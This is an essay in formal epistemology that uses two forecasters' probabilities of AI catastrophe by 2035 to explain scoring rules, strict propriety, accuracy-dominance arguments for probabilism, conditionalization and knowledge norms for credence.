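# Accuracy or knowledge as the aim of credence, and what makes an estimate of AI catastrophe good

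## What a probability of AI catastrophe is and what it might aim at

A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, written as a number from 0 to 1 or as a percentage. People who work on artificial intelligence informally use "p(doom)" for a person's credence that AI will cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Philosophers disagree about what makes any credence a good one. James Joyce and Richard Pettigrew hold that credences aim at accuracy, meaning closeness to the truth. Sarah Moss argues that credences can also amount to knowledge, which suggests a different standard of success.

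Suppose two forecasters, Ana and Ben, each estimate the probability that AI will cause the death or permanent disempowerment of most people by the end of 2035. Ana gives it 20% and Ben gives it 1%. They have read much the same material and understand the question in the same way. What would make either estimate good?

One natural answer is that the better estimate is the one closer to what happens, which is Ana's if the catastrophe comes and Ben's if it does not. But suppose Ben settled on 1% because he finds the subject embarrassing, while Ana spent a year on her estimate. If 2035 arrived without a catastrophe, Ben's estimate would still be closer to the truth. The two views differ largely over whether that is a problem.

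### Credence, chance and evidential probability

In the standard model, a person's credences form a function c that assigns a number to each proposition the person has an opinion about. The function is a probability function if it satisfies three axioms: no proposition gets less than 0, any proposition true by logic alone gets 1, and when two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of the two credences. Since the catastrophe either happens or does not, Ana's credence that it does not happen must be 80%, and Ben's must be 99%.

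It also follows that if one proposition entails another, credence in the first should not exceed credence in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) calls this rule No Drop. If A entails B, then B can be true with or without A, so c(B) = c(A) + c(B and not A), and the last term cannot be negative. Ana therefore should not give 25% to AI killing everyone by the end of 2035, because that outcome entails the event to which she gives 20%. Nor should she give 25% to that event happening by the end of 2030.

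Ana's 20 and 80, Ben's 1 and 99, and even 97 and 3 all satisfy the axioms, so choosing between Ana and Ben takes something more. Two other kinds of probability look like candidates. Chance is the objective probability of an event, a feature of the world and not of anyone's opinion. Evidential probability is the degree to which a body of evidence supports a proposition.

Chance, evidential support and credence can all differ in a simple case. A box holds two coins, one with heads on both sides and one with tails on both sides. Someone draws a coin without looking and gets ready to toss it. The chance of heads is already 0 or 1, depending on which coin was drawn. The evidence supports heads to degree 0.5. A bystander who feels lucky may have a credence of 0.7 in heads.

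Ana's 20% describes how confident she is. There may also be an objective chance of catastrophe by 2035, but it would change as companies and governments act, and nobody can measure it. Evidential probability depends on the evidence, so if Ana and Ben have the same evidence, it is the same for both. To conclude that at least one of them has made a mistake, we must also assume the Uniqueness Thesis, which says that any body of evidence makes exactly one set of credences rational. Permissivists reject this thesis and hold that some evidence allows more than one rational set, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. A permissivist could call both Ana and Ben rational, though 1% and 20% are far apart for rational responses to the same evidence.

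Public argument about p(doom) often confuses these kinds of probability. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the probability that AI kills all humans above 10%. Shendruk (2026) objected in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that such a figure "sounds scientific" but has no data behind it. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, has given 10% to 20%, but he told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making a "wild guess" (Scribner 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). Both remarks are fair warnings against reading the number as a measured chance, but they don't show that Hubinger or Hinton lacks the credence he reports, or that the evidence supports every number equally well.

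### What the number is a probability of

Ana and Ben at least assign probabilities to the same proposition, but published estimates often concern different ones. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe, lists what a forecaster must specify before a probability means anything: the event, the setting in which people deploy the AI, the time span, and the evidence and assumptions behind the assessment.

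A probability of AI catastrophe first needs a defined event. Scribner notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds an easily overlooked case, in which humanity permanently loses meaningful agency through gradual institutional change, without any single catastrophe. Ana and Ben's wording covers that case if AI is the cause and the loss is complete by the end of 2035, so a forecaster who considers only sudden disasters is answering a narrower question. One person's estimate can vary widely with the choice of event. In April 2023, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave 22% to an AI takeover, 20% to most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and 46% to humanity irreversibly ruining its future within the same ten years.

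The date attached to a probability can easily be changed or lost when others report it. Hubinger's words were ">10% within the next decade". Shendruk quoted them correctly but then restated them as a risk "by 2030", which is a much stronger claim because it gives the same probability for less than half the time. CBS News ran the headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, with no date. Hubinger's figure is also a lower bound, not a single number. Philosophers call this kind of credence imprecise and model it as a set of credence functions, here all those that give the event a probability above 0.1.

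Conditions are harder to spot than dates, and they can account for an entire disagreement. Write D for the catastrophe and S for the arrival by 2035 of superintelligence, AI far better than humans at almost everything. Then

c(D) = c(S) × c(D given S) + c(not S) × c(D given not S).

Suppose Ana and Ben both think the catastrophe can't happen without superintelligence and has a 40% chance of happening if superintelligence arrives. Ana thinks superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving, so her total probability of catastrophe is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. Ben thinks it has a 2.5% chance, so his is 0.025 × 0.4 = 1%. Both would answer 40% if asked for p(doom) "given superintelligence", so they agree about how dangerous the technology is and disagree only about how fast it will move.

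Surveys show how much wording might matter, though they don't cleanly isolate its effect. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al. 2024) reports a 2023 survey that put three versions of an extinction question to AI researchers. The median probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 5%, and it was also 5% when the question added "within the next 100 years". It was 10% when the question specified human inability to control advanced AI as the cause. This last event is narrower than the first, so No Drop would lead us to expect a lower figure. Individual respondents needn't have broken the rule, because each saw only one version. Still, one coherent person could not hold all three medians as probabilities, and anyone who quotes "the expert median" is quoting the result for one particular wording.

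*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at Harvard that adapted the first of those questions and added the word "unimpeded" in parentheses. The median answer before the event fell in the band from 40% to 60%. We can't tell how much the added word affected that result, because the audience had chosen to attend, the answers were given in bands, and AI had progressed for more than two years since the earlier survey.

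A claim can also have a date but no number. In November 2026 Christiano, who helped to invent the technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, spoke at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. He told the audience that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia). For an event this bad, some people would call a 5% risk high. Even Ben might call his 1% high if he compares it with the risk that a regulator tolerates from a nuclear plant. So the sentence does not specify a credence, and a scoring rule, which penalises a credence by its distance from the truth, cannot be applied to it.

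*Driverless* (Wells 2026) reports that by a takeover Christiano meant a situation in which AI systems with goals of their own "call the shots" and a person who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one individual against the US military. He called it "something like a coin flip" within three years if AI development goes on as fast as possible. A week later, in an interview with Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*), he said that the risk over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers press ahead without precautions. None of this commits him to a particular answer to Ana and Ben's question. If a takeover counts as permanent disempowerment, an unconditional 50% for the next three years would oblige him, by No Drop, to give at least 50% to their proposition, but his estimate was conditional on development going as fast as possible.

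### Knowledge and luck

Philosophers have mostly studied knowledge as a matter of full belief, the attitude of taking something to be so. To know that the library is open, a person must believe it, it must be true, and the belief must be justified. In 1963 Edmund Gettier showed that these conditions are not enough. In his best-known case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job, and without realising it, he has ten coins in his own pocket too. His belief is true and justified, but he is right by luck, and most philosophers agree that he does not know.

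Philosophers have proposed two conditions to rule out the kind of luck that spoils knowledge. A belief is safe if the believer could not easily have been wrong. Smith's belief is not safe, because he could easily have had nine coins. A belief is sensitive if the believer would not have held it, by the same method, had it been false. Smith's belief is not sensitive either, because he would have reached the same conclusion with nine coins. Neither condition is generally accepted. Timothy Williamson concluded from decades of failed definitions that knowledge has no non-circular analysis, so philosophers should explain other things in terms of it.

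Even high confidence can fall short of knowledge. Before a lottery draw, many people find it improper to say flatly that a particular ticket will lose, however many tickets there are, and many also think that nobody knows it will. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* presents this as evidence that people should assert only what they know. By the same reasoning, Ben's 99% confidence that there will be no catastrophe does not by itself amount to knowledge.

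Ana seems less likely than Smith to have knowledge. She does not believe that the catastrophe will happen, and her 20% credence is not true or false in the way that his belief is. She might know something related, such as that her evidence supports the catastrophe to degree 0.2. Moss proposes something bolder, that the 20% credence itself can be knowledge, even without a full belief about chances or evidence.

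### Three things that "aim" can mean

Credences have no intentions, so talk of their aim is shorthand for any of at least three claims. Joyce and Pettigrew's view conflicts with a knowledge view like Moss's on only some of them.

"Aim" may mean **the sole source of value**. On the accuracy-first view, closeness to the truth is the only basic epistemic value of a credence, and every rule for credences has to follow from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this style of argument with full beliefs. Suppose a true belief is worth R and a false one −W, where W is larger than R and both are positive. Someone who believes two propositions that cannot both be true gets R − W if one is true and −2W if neither is. Both totals are negative, so suspending judgement on both propositions, which gets 0, is better in either case. The rule against believing inconsistent pairs therefore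 follows from the value of truth and the principle that one should not choose an option that is worse in every case. Joyce and Pettigrew use the same style of argument to derive the probability axioms from the accuracy of credences.

The two views can conflict here. Simion (2025), in *Knowledge-First Epistemology*, holds that knowledge has a different kind of value from mere true belief, and that the function of inquiry, which she takes to include forming credences, is to produce knowledge. She argues that practices tend to aim at the most valuable thing they can achieve. Driving, for example, aims at getting people to their destination, not to a point one inch short of it. If she is right, a 20% credence that amounts to knowledge is more valuable than an equally accurate 20% credence reached by luck, whereas the two are equally valuable if accuracy is the only basic value. But her premise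 that knowledge is easy to achieve rests on examples like the computer on her desk and the capital of France, which are very unlike questions about 2035. She also allows that an inquiry may aim at the next best thing where knowledge is out of reach, so her argument alone does not establish that knowledge is the aim for Ana and Ben.

"Aim" may instead mean **a norm that every credence should meet**. In the debate about assertion, a knowledge norm is "assert something only if you know it". The counterpart for credences would be "have a credence only if it amounts to knowledge". On Williamson's account, someone who falls short through no fault of their own has an excuse but has still broken the norm. Full accuracy is unworkable as such a norm, because only credences of 0 and 1 can be fully accurate. Ana and Ben would both break it whatever happens. Accuracy-first philosophers look for norms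 that a person can follow, such as obeying the probability axioms.

Whether there is a conflict here depends on where the knowledge norm comes from. Someone who values only accuracy can accept a knowledge norm if following it tends to make credences more accurate, just as a driver who cares only about arriving safely can accept a speed limit. The conflict arises if the norm is basic rather than derived from the aim of accuracy. Suppose that nobody can know how probable an AI catastrophe is. Any credence Ana might have would then violate a basic knowledge norm, while on the accuracy-first view she would do nothing wrong by keeping the one that her evidence best supports.

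Finally, "aim" may mean **a standard for criticising credences**, and in this sense the views are compatible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "How do you know?" is nearly always a fair response to an assertion, even if the speaker never mentioned knowledge. We can ask Ana much the same question today, nine years before her date, about how she knows that 1% is too low. Someone who believes credence aims at accuracy has good reason to want her answer, since good reasons are a sign that a credence is likely to be accurate. In 2036 the same person can also score her number against the outcome. The two criticisms can conflict. If nothing happens by the end of 2035, Ben will have the better score, even if he could never say how he knew.

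## How scoring rules measure the accuracy of a credence

To say that Ben would have the better score, we need a rule that turns a credence and an outcome into a number. Accuracy-first philosophers use such rules to score forecasts after the event, and also to argue for the probability axioms and for rules for handling evidence.

*A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (Joyce 1998) starts from a contrast between guessing and estimating. Someone who guesses how many hits a baseball player will get in his next ten at-bats wants the exact number, so a near miss is as bad as a wild one, whereas someone who estimates the number wants to be close. An estimate of 3.27 hits can be good even though nobody ever gets 3.27 hits. On Joyce's account, full beliefs are like guesses and credences are like estimates. A credence estimates a proposition's truth value, which is 1 if the proposition is true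 and 0 if it is false. Ana's credence of 0.2 will therefore be off by 0.8 if her proposition is true and by 0.2 if it is false.

Pettigrew makes a stronger claim, known as veritism, that all epistemic value derives from truth or accuracy. In the version from his 2016 book, which he summarises in *Précis of Accuracy and the Laws of Credence* (2018), the ideal credences give 1 to every truth and 0 to every falsehood, and the purely epistemic value of anyone's actual credences is how close they come to that ideal. If it is also good for credences to fit together, or to fit the evidence, that must be because doing so serves accuracy. Critics reply that some epistemic virtues have nothing to do with accuracy. Joyce stops short of veritism in *Accuracy and Coherence* (2009). He calls accuracy an overriding epistemic value but allows that others, such as informativeness, may count too.

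He also warns against picturing Ana as picking a number to get a low penalty, as a weather forecaster might if her pay depended on her score. "Believing is not an action," he writes. Other people can use a score to evaluate the credence she has.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Glenn Brier, a meteorologist, proposed the Brier score in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. For a single credence c in a proposition with truth value v, it is (v − c)². The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the credence given to the actual outcome, so it is −ln c if the proposition is true and −ln(1 − c) if it is false. Both scores are penalties, so lower is better.

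| | Catastrophe by the end of 2035 | No catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Ana (20%), Brier | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Ben (1%), Brier | 0.9801 | 0.0001 |
| Ana (20%), logarithmic | 1.609 | 0.223 |
| Ben (1%), logarithmic | 4.605 | 0.010 |

In each outcome, the same forecaster does better on both scores, but the scores differ in how much they penalise confident error, which matters for rare events. The Brier penalty for a single credence is at most 1, so someone who gave the catastrophe a credence of 0 would do only slightly worse than Ben if it happened. The logarithmic penalty for the same mistake is infinite.

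We can score several credences together by adding up their Brier scores. Some authors take the average instead, which gives the same ranking when everyone is scored on the same propositions.

### Strict propriety

We square the distance because plain distance causes a problem with the score a forecaster should expect before anyone knows the outcome. Under plain distance, Ana's penalty would be 0.8 if the catastrophe happens and 0.2 if it doesn't.

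Suppose her credence is p and she considers how some number q would score. She weights each possible penalty by her credence in the outcome that would bring it:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

This follows from expanding the left side to p − 2pq + q², then adding and subtracting p². The term p(1 − p) is the same whatever q is. The other term is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so someone whose credence is p expects reporting q instead to add (q − p)² to her penalty. Ana expects a penalty of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for her own 20% and 0.16 + 0.19² = 0.1961 for Ben's 1%.

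With plain distance, the expected penalty is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. For Ana this comes to 0.2 + 0.6q, which is 0.32 for her own credence and 0.2 for a credence of 0. She would expect to be more accurate if she were certain there will be no catastrophe, even though she thinks there is a one in five chance of it. Anyone with a credence above 50% would likewise expect to be most accurate with a credence of 100%.

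A scoring rule is strictly proper if anyone whose credences obey the probability axioms expects those credences to score better than any others. Joyce shows that, among rules that raise the distance to some power, only the rule that squares it is strictly proper. If the distance were cubed, Ana would expect to score best by reporting one third, which is closer to the middle than her actual credence. A power between 1 and 2 would instead lead her to report a number closer to 0 than her credence.

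The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. Its expected value, −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), has slope −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p. There are infinitely many strictly proper scores. We can choose almost any penalty for credences in truths that falls smoothly as the credence rises, then calculate a matching penalty for credences in falsehoods. For example, if the penalty for a credence c in a truth is (1 − c)³, the matching penalty for the same credence in a falsehood is (3c² − 2c³)/2.

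Strict propriety implies that Ana and Ben each expect to score better than the other. On the Brier score, each expects the other's penalty to be 0.0361 higher, because (q − p)² is the same whichever of their credences is p. On the logarithmic score, Ana expects to win by 0.43 and Ben by 0.18. Joyce counts the symmetry in favour of the Brier score. He quotes the economist Reinhard Selten, who argued that if one of two probabilities is right and we don't know which, a fair measure should put the wrong one equally far from the truth in either case.

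A good score lets everyone approve of their own credences. Joyce, adapting an argument of Allan Gibbard's, argues that the alternative is worse. Someone who expects different credences to be more accurate than her own has a reason, supplied by her own credences, not to rely on them. He compares her to a person who says "it is raining, but I don't believe it is". But a forecaster who gave the catastrophe 97% because of a nightmare would also approve of his own credences, as long as he gave 3% to its not happening. So before 2036, if Ana argues against Ben from the score alone, he can make the same argument against her.

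### The dominance argument for the probability axioms

An older argument for the probability axioms is that if a person's credences violate them and she bets in line with those credences, a bookmaker can sell her a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. Critics objected that losing money has nothing to do with whether her opinions are true. Joyce agreed, and adapted Bruno de Finetti's theorem about penalties in a betting game so that the penalties measured distance from the truth.

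Pettigrew (2022), in *Accuracy-First Epistemology Without Additivity*, gives what he considers the best version of the argument. It has three premises:

1. Credences are epistemically better the more accurate they are, and any legitimate measure of their inaccuracy is strictly proper and continuous (a tiny change in a credence never makes the score jump).
2. It is irrational to have certain credences if some alternative is more accurate in every possible case. Philosophers say that the alternative dominates them.
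3. For any credences that violate the probability axioms, there are credences that obey the axioms and dominate them.

So rational credences obey the axioms.

Suppose a third forecaster, Carl, gives 0.20 to the catastrophe and 0.90 to its not happening. He violates the axioms, because the two numbers add up to 1.10. Someone else gives 0.15 and 0.85. If the catastrophe happens, Carl's total Brier score is 0.8² + 0.9² = 1.45, and the other person's is 0.85² + 0.85² = 1.445. If it doesn't happen, Carl gets 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05 and the other person gets 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.045. Carl's score is worse either way, and he could have worked that out without knowing anything about AI.

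A graph shows why this always works for the Brier score. Carl's credences are the point (0.20, 0.90), the two possible truths are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the pairs that obey the axioms form the straight line between those truths. The shortest path from Carl's point to that line meets it at a right angle, at (0.15, 0.85). By Pythagoras's theorem, Carl's squared distance from either truth equals the squared distance from (0.15, 0.85) to that truth plus the squared length of the path. The path's squared length is 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005, which is how much Carl loses in each case. A point already on the line can get closer to one truth only by moving away from the other, so no other point dominates it.

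The same reasoning supports No Drop. Suppose Ana broke that rule by giving 25% to AI killing everyone and only 20% to the broader event, which must happen if AI kills everyone. Giving 22.5% to both would be more accurate whether AI killed everyone, the broader event happened without everyone being killed, or neither happened.

The second premise comes from ordinary decision theory. If carrying an umbrella is better for you when it rains and also when it doesn't, it is irrational to leave it at home. This principle is plausible only where the choice doesn't affect which case occurs, so the argument assumes that a forecaster's credence does not affect whether the catastrophe happens. Joyce now prefers to replace this premise with the claim that the dominated credences are irrational because the person's evidence supports the alternative better. Pettigrew regards this as one of his main disagreements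 with Joyce. It matters to the veritist because, if the argument needs a basic principle about evidential support, it no longer derives the axioms from the value of accuracy alone.

Aaron Bronfman objected that there are many strictly proper scores, and the credences that dominate Carl's on one score may not dominate them on another. If no single alternative is better on every legitimate score, Carl can't switch to any of them without risking a loss on some score. Joyce compares him to a Bostonian who would be better off in Sydney but worse off in Coober Pedy according to one theory of well-being, and the reverse according to another. It doesn't follow that she would be better off in Australia. Joyce answers that the objection fails if exactly one score is correct in any given context, even if nobody knows which. In his 2016 book, Pettigrew responds more directly by arguing that the Brier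 score, a formula for marking weather forecasts, is the only legitimate one, though this is a strong claim to prove.

The conclusion is modest in any case, since Ana's and Ben's credences both obey the axioms and neither pair dominates the other.

### Which scores are legitimate

The dominance argument fails if plain distance is a legitimate measure of inaccuracy, so the argument's defenders need a reason to exclude that measure. Excluding it only because it doesn't yield the probability axioms would be circular.

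Joyce first proposed six conditions that any reasonable measure of accuracy should meet. Most are uncontroversial. For instance, moving one credence closer to the truth while leaving the others unchanged must always improve accuracy. The controversial condition, convexity, requires that if two different sets of credences are equally inaccurate, the set halfway between them is more accurate than either. Joyce's reason was that "extremism in the pursuit of accuracy is no virtue". If a change in someone's credences doesn't make them more accurate, a second change of the same size in the same direction shouldn't either.

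In *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism* (2002), Maher replied that one of Joyce's arguments for his conditions is invalid and another has a false premise. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* explains, the reasoning about extremism shows only that the compromise should not be less accurate than both of the originals, so it might be exactly as accurate. Suppose two propositions are false, and one person has credences of 0.2 and 0.4 in them while another has 0.4 and 0.2. On plain distance, both pairs have an inaccuracy of 0.6, and so does the compromise of 0.3 and 0.3. On the Brier score, each pair has an inaccuracy of 0.20 and the compromise has 0.18. Joyce's condition therefore excludes plain distance, though his reason for the condition doesn't justify excluding it. Maher thought plain distance a perfectly natural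 measure, and he showed that the dominance argument fails without the stronger condition.

Joyce replied in 2009 that plain distance gives absurd results. Someone about to roll a fair die should give each face a credence of 1/6. Her average penalty on plain distance is then 10/36, whichever face comes up. If she gave every face 0, her average penalty would be 6/36. So on this measure she is always more accurate if she is certain that the die will land on no face.

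Joyce turned this complaint into a general requirement called coherent admissibility. A score is unreasonable if, for some credences that obey the axioms, there is an alternative that does at least as well in every case. He argued that any credences that obey the axioms could be the right ones to have. A person might learn that the objective chances equal those numbers and learn nothing else relevant, and then she ought to match them. A score on which other credences are bound to do at least as well would wrongly count against her. Joyce proved that this requirement and some mild conditions are enough for a dominance argument covering any set of propositions of which exactly one must be true. The proof doesn't cover scores that can become infinite, such as the logarithmic score.

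There are two main objections to coherent admissibility. Alan Hájek doubts that every set of credences could match the chances, since people also have credences about what the chances are, and those propositions may not have chances of their own. A similar doubt arises about credences in ethics and mathematics. The other objection is that the argument would also apply to credences that violate the axioms. Suppose a mischievous god convinces someone that a particular set of such credences is the uniquely rational response to her evidence. By the same reasoning, no legitimate score could allow anything to dominate them. A defender will answer that such credences could never be rational, but the dominance argument was supposed to prove that. I think the die example discredits plain distance for anyone who already trusts the 1/6, but it is less effective against a determined opponent of the axioms.

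J. Robert G. Williams and Pettigrew start instead from a remark of Frank Ramsey's about toadstools. If a man has the same confidence that each yellow toadstool is unwholesome, the best level for that confidence is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. Williams and Pettigrew turn this into a test for scores. For any set of propositions, among people who give the same credence to all of them, the most accurate on a legitimate score must be the person whose credence equals the proportion of the propositions that are true.

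Suppose that two of ten propositions are true. If someone gives all ten a credence of q, their average Brier score is 0.2(1 − q)² + 0.8q². This is the same expression that gave Ana's expected score, so the best value of q is 0.2. With plain distance the best value is 0, so plain distance fails the test. Williams and Pettigrew proved that, among continuous scores that add up the penalties for individual credences, all the strictly proper ones pass and no others do.

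This seems the best of the three defences, because the test doesn't assume that anyone should obey the probability axioms. It does assume that a uniform credence can do no better than match the proportion of truths, which someone who measures inaccuracy by plain distance could deny. The test also doesn't make calibration itself the measure of accuracy. In an example from Joyce, two of four propositions are true. Someone who gives 0.5 to all four is perfectly calibrated. Someone who gives 1 to each truth, and 0.1 and 0 to the falsehoods, is slightly worse calibrated but closer to the truth on every proposition.

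Strictly proper scores also have a practical defence, which Ben Levinstein developed from results by Mark Schervish. It scores a credence by how well it would guide decisions, averaged over many possible decisions. For example, tickets that pay £1 if it rains tomorrow might be on sale at every price from £0 to £1. Someone with credence c in rain would buy all those that cost less than £c. If it rains, she misses the profit on the tickets priced above £c, which is (1 − c)²/2 when averaged over all the tickets on sale. If it stays dry, she loses what she paid for her tickets, which is c²/2 on the same average. These losses are half the Brier penalties. Weighting the prices differently gives other strictly proper scores. A veritist may not welcome this defence, since it makes accuracy look valuable for the sake of good decisions.

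The simple logarithmic score can't be used to argue for the axioms, because it depends only on the credence given to what happened. Someone who gave 100% to the catastrophe and also 100% to its not happening would get a perfect score of 0 in either case. The score is therefore strictly proper only in comparisons among people who obey the axioms. Pettigrew describes a repair that adds each credence to the penalty, so that the penalty for a credence c is −ln c + c in a truth and c in a falsehood. He also shows that the dominance argument doesn't need the assumption that the inaccuracy of a whole set of credences is the sum of the inaccuracies of its members. That assumption is questionable, because accuracy might depend partly on how a person's credences relate to each other.

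### Updating on evidence and matching chances

The probability axioms don't limit how Ana may change her credences. Suppose she can commission an audit of AI developers that has an 80% chance of producing a warning if the catastrophe is coming and a 20% chance if it isn't. What credence in catastrophe should she plan to adopt after each result?

Under the standard rule, conditionalization, her credence in D after learning E should equal her old credence in D given E, which is c(D and E)/c(E). Before learning whether there is a warning, she gives 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to a catastrophe with a warning and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 to a false alarm, so a warning would raise her credence in a catastrophe to 0.16/0.32 = 50%. She gives 0.04 to a catastrophe without a warning and 0.64 to neither, so the absence of a warning would lower her credence to 0.04/0.68, or about 5.9%.

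Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved that, on any strictly proper score, Ana expects this plan to make her more accurate than any other plan would. The proof applies strict propriety to each result separately. She now thinks that half of the cases with a warning end in catastrophe. If she planned to adopt a credence r other than 0.5 after a warning, she would expect her penalty in those cases to be higher by (r − 0.5)².

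If she neglects how unlikely she thought the catastrophe was before the audit, she can lose all the accuracy she could expect to gain from it. Suppose she reasons that the audit is right 80% of the time, and so plans on a credence of 80% after a warning and 20% after no warning. Her expected Brier score is then 0.16, the same as if she ignored the audit and stayed at 20%.

Greaves and Wallace's proof covers plans made in advance by someone who knows the possible results and will learn which one is true. Pettigrew doubts that Ana must also carry out the plan when the warning comes, and defends conditionalization only as a rule for planning. Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2009), in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II*, derive the main Bayesian rules from the norm that a person ought to minimise the inaccuracy of her credences. Their argument for actually updating, as the Stanford Encyclopedia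 of Philosophy sets it out, is that once Ana has learned E, she should use her old credences to judge which new ones would be most accurate, counting only the cases in which E is true. If the scoring rule is strictly proper, this gives her the same credences as the plan.

Pettigrew argues in a similar way that credences should match known chances. Suppose someone knows that the chance of an event is between 70% and 90%, but has a credence of 98%. If the chance is 90%, a credence of 98% makes her expected Brier score 0.08² = 0.0064 worse than it would be if her credence matched the chance, while a credence of 90% makes it no worse. If the chance is 70%, the two credences make it 0.0784 and 0.04 worse. Whatever the chance is within that range, 90% has the better expected score. On Pettigrew's principle, a credence is irrational if some alternative has a better expected score on every possible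 chance. The argument doesn't explain why credences should be judged by chances, and it gives Ana little help, since nobody can tell her that the chance of catastrophe lies within some narrow range.

Pettigrew also derives, more hesitantly, a rule that people with no evidence should give every possibility the same credence. The extra premise is extreme caution, which means choosing the credence whose worst possible score is least bad. Ben's worst Brier score is 0.9801 and Ana's is 0.64, but the worst score for a credence of 50% is 0.25. However, the same caution would keep a person with evidence at 50% for as long as both outcomes remained possible, which conflicts with conditionalization. Christopher Meacham has raised a similar objection, that the principles of choice behind the various accuracy arguments may not be compatible. Pettigrew can restrict extreme caution to people without evidence,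 but then he needs a reason based on accuracy for the restriction.

### The value of more evidence

Suppose Ana commissions the audit and plans to conditionalize. She has a 32% chance of ending up with a credence of 50%, which would give her an expected Brier score of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. She has a 68% chance of ending up at 5.9%, which would give her an expected score of about 0.055. Her expected score before she sees the result is therefore 0.32 × 0.25 + 0.68 × 0.055, or about 0.118, compared with 0.16 without the audit.

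The improvement of 0.042 is the probability-weighted average of the squared distances her credence might move, which are 0.3² with probability 0.32 and about 0.14² with probability 0.68. An audit that was equally likely to give a warning whether or not the catastrophe was coming would not change her credence, so she would expect no gain in accuracy from it. On every strictly proper score, a person who will conditionalize expects to become more accurate by looking at evidence that might change her credence. This is an epistemic version of a theorem that I. J. Good proved about the practical value of free information.

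Ana may still be unlucky. If the audit gives a false alarm, she will raise her credence to 50% and get a penalty of 0.25, when keeping her original credence would have given her 0.04. The theorem also leaves out the money and time the audit takes, which she has to weigh against the gain in accuracy.

The accuracy-first view can explain why it made sense for Ana to spend a year on her estimate, even if Ben turns out to be closer to the truth. She could reasonably expect the work to make her estimate more accurate. But the value of evidence depends on the credence a person starts with. If Ben commissioned the same audit, a warning would raise his credence from 1% to only 3.9%, and his expected Brier score would fall from 0.0099 to about 0.0097. By his own estimate, the audit is worth roughly 1/200 of what it is worth to Ana. Someone who settled on 1% out of embarrassment can therefore use that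 credence to justify not looking for more evidence.

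## Is accuracy the only thing that makes a credence good?

Ben settled on a 1% credence in AI catastrophe because the subject embarrasses him, and most people would find fault with that credence even if no catastrophe happens. A veritist has to explain the fault in terms of accuracy. The explanation can't rest on Ben's own expectations, because on any strictly proper score he expects 1% to be more accurate than any other number.

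### Evidence

The obvious explanation is that Ben's credence doesn't fit his evidence. But a credence that fits the evidence can be less accurate than one that doesn't. Suppose the evidence supports a catastrophe to degree 0.2 and none happens. Ana's 20% fits the evidence and Ben's 1% doesn't, yet Ben gets the better accuracy score. If only accuracy matters, it isn't clear why anyone should care whether a credence fits the evidence.

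Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson turned this worry into a problem for Joyce's dominance argument. Meacham's *Can All-Accuracy Accounts Justify Evidential Norms?* gives a simple version of their case, taken from Pettigrew. Someone knows that the chance of A is 0.6 and knows nothing else about the chances. She gives credence 0.6 to both A and not-A, which violates the probability axioms. Her total Brier penalty is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not A is true. If she gave 0.5 to each, her penalty would be 0.50 in either case, so that pair dominates hers. But a credence of 0.5 in A doesn't match the chance she knows, and every other pair that dominates hers has the same problem. If she keeps 0.6 for A, any change to her credence in not-A makes her more accurate in one case and less accurate in the other.

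Whether her credences pass therefore depends on which rule we apply first. If we first discard every pair of credences that ignores the known chance, no remaining pair dominates hers, so she passes. If we first discard dominated pairs, she fails, and the only remaining pair that fits the known chance is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for not-A.

Pettigrew replies by keeping accuracy as the only value and changing the principle of choice. His chance-based principle compares credences by their expected scores on each possible chance. With a chance of 0.6, the pair 0.6 and 0.4 has an expected penalty of 0.6 × 0.32 + 0.4 × 0.72 = 0.48, which is lower than both her own 0.52 and the 0.50 for an even split. So the credences that respect the evidence also have the best expected accuracy. Pettigrew thinks he can derive any other evidential norm by pairing accuracy with a suitable principle of choice.

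Meacham doubts that the principles are compatible. He argues that being dominated counts against a credence only if nothing counts against the alternative that dominates it. The case above passes this test because the chance-based principle yields the probability axioms by itself. But Pettigrew also uses a principle of extreme caution about the worst possible score to argue that people without evidence should divide their credence equally among the possibilities. Under mild assumptions about what the chances might be, no credence satisfies both the chance-based principle and extreme caution, so neither derivation works if both principles apply. Pettigrew could answer by giving up extreme caution, which he defends only hesitantly.

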